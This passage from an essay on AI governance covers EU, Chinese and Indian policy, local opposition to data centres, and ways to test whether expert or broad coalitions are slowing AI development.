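### Outside the United States

The European Union has relied more on experts and officials. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which is presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Those companies must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The main resistance came from national governments. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for such models, partly to protect European developers such as France's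 Mistral. The rules survived in a lighter form without a mass campaign behind them, but they do not limit the speed of development. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing another part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, after companies complained of the burden.

Both kinds of coalition have held up data centres in Europe. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a party that opposed a giant data centre for Meta won the local election in March 2022. Meta gave up the project that year but went on training large models. In Ireland, the grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin from about 2021 because it feared electricity shortages. The Irish engineers probably held up more capacity than the Dutch voters did, and neither group acted out of fear of AI.

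China has no contested elections and few independent campaign groups, so experts who want slower AI there must rely mainly on persuading officials. Some leading Chinese scientists share their Western colleagues' fears. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Hinton and Bengio at a meeting in Beijing that called for "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Officials already require companies to submit public chatbots for security assessment, though mainly to control what the chatbots produce. If the Chinese government decided to slow down, nobody could sue it for doing so. Experts with access to a few senior officials might therefore achieve more than they could in Washington, but they could not appeal to the public if those officials disagreed.

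Residents have sometimes blocked construction projects even in China. In 2016, the city of Lianyungang suspended work connected with a nuclear reprocessing plant after street protests. But ordinary Chinese people are fairly relaxed about AI by international standards, and few people live near a data centre in a thinly populated western province.

The Indian government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their principles. Few people in India are mainly concerned about AI and most trust the state to regulate it, so neither kind of coalition has much of a base there yet. That could change if the country's many software workers began to lose jobs. Their worry would be unusual among the educated in having a direct economic cause.

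Various American politicians want an agreement with China. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on a ban, and Representative Ro Khanna called for inspections and safety standards. Amodei welcomed the White House's plan for a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Casar has met opposition, including from the tech industry, to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. A hotline is far short of a slowdown, but every step towards such an agreement would weaken that objection.

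### What would show either side wrong

Researchers could test the backlash argument by describing the same limit on AI to two random groups of Republicans and telling only one group that Amodei supports it. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall in support. An ordinary poll is too small for this, since AP-NORC's whole September sample contained perhaps 850 Republicans. If support didn't fall, the fear that elite sponsors hurt the cause would look exaggerated. Repeating the experiment with Coxon or a laid-off programmer as the named supporter would test whether the messenger's sacrifice matters as much as the theory predicts.

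AP-NORC's next survey will offer an easier check. In September, the share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too quickly was 22 points higher than the share of Republicans. If the gap grew to 35 points a year later, mostly because Republicans' views changed, that would suggest party loyalty was overtaking shared worry. If the gap held steady after a year of attacks from the president, that would count against the backlash argument.

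The view that worry among the educated helps the coalition depends heavily on what companies do. If evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI publicly report a broken promise, and the company delays a model as a result while a competitor releases one, then expert pressure will have slowed a release even though the delay put the company at a disadvantage. If a year passes in which evaluators publish nothing critical and every model ships on schedule, it will be hard to distinguish the September calls from public relations. An accident would make the effect of expert pressure harder to judge, since a delay after a disaster would be little evidence of what warnings can do without one.

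The main sign to watch for that the broad coalition is slowing AI is a leading company missing a training run because a town refused to let it build a data center. No company has reported this, though companies would have an incentive to if it happened, if only to persuade Congress to override the towns.
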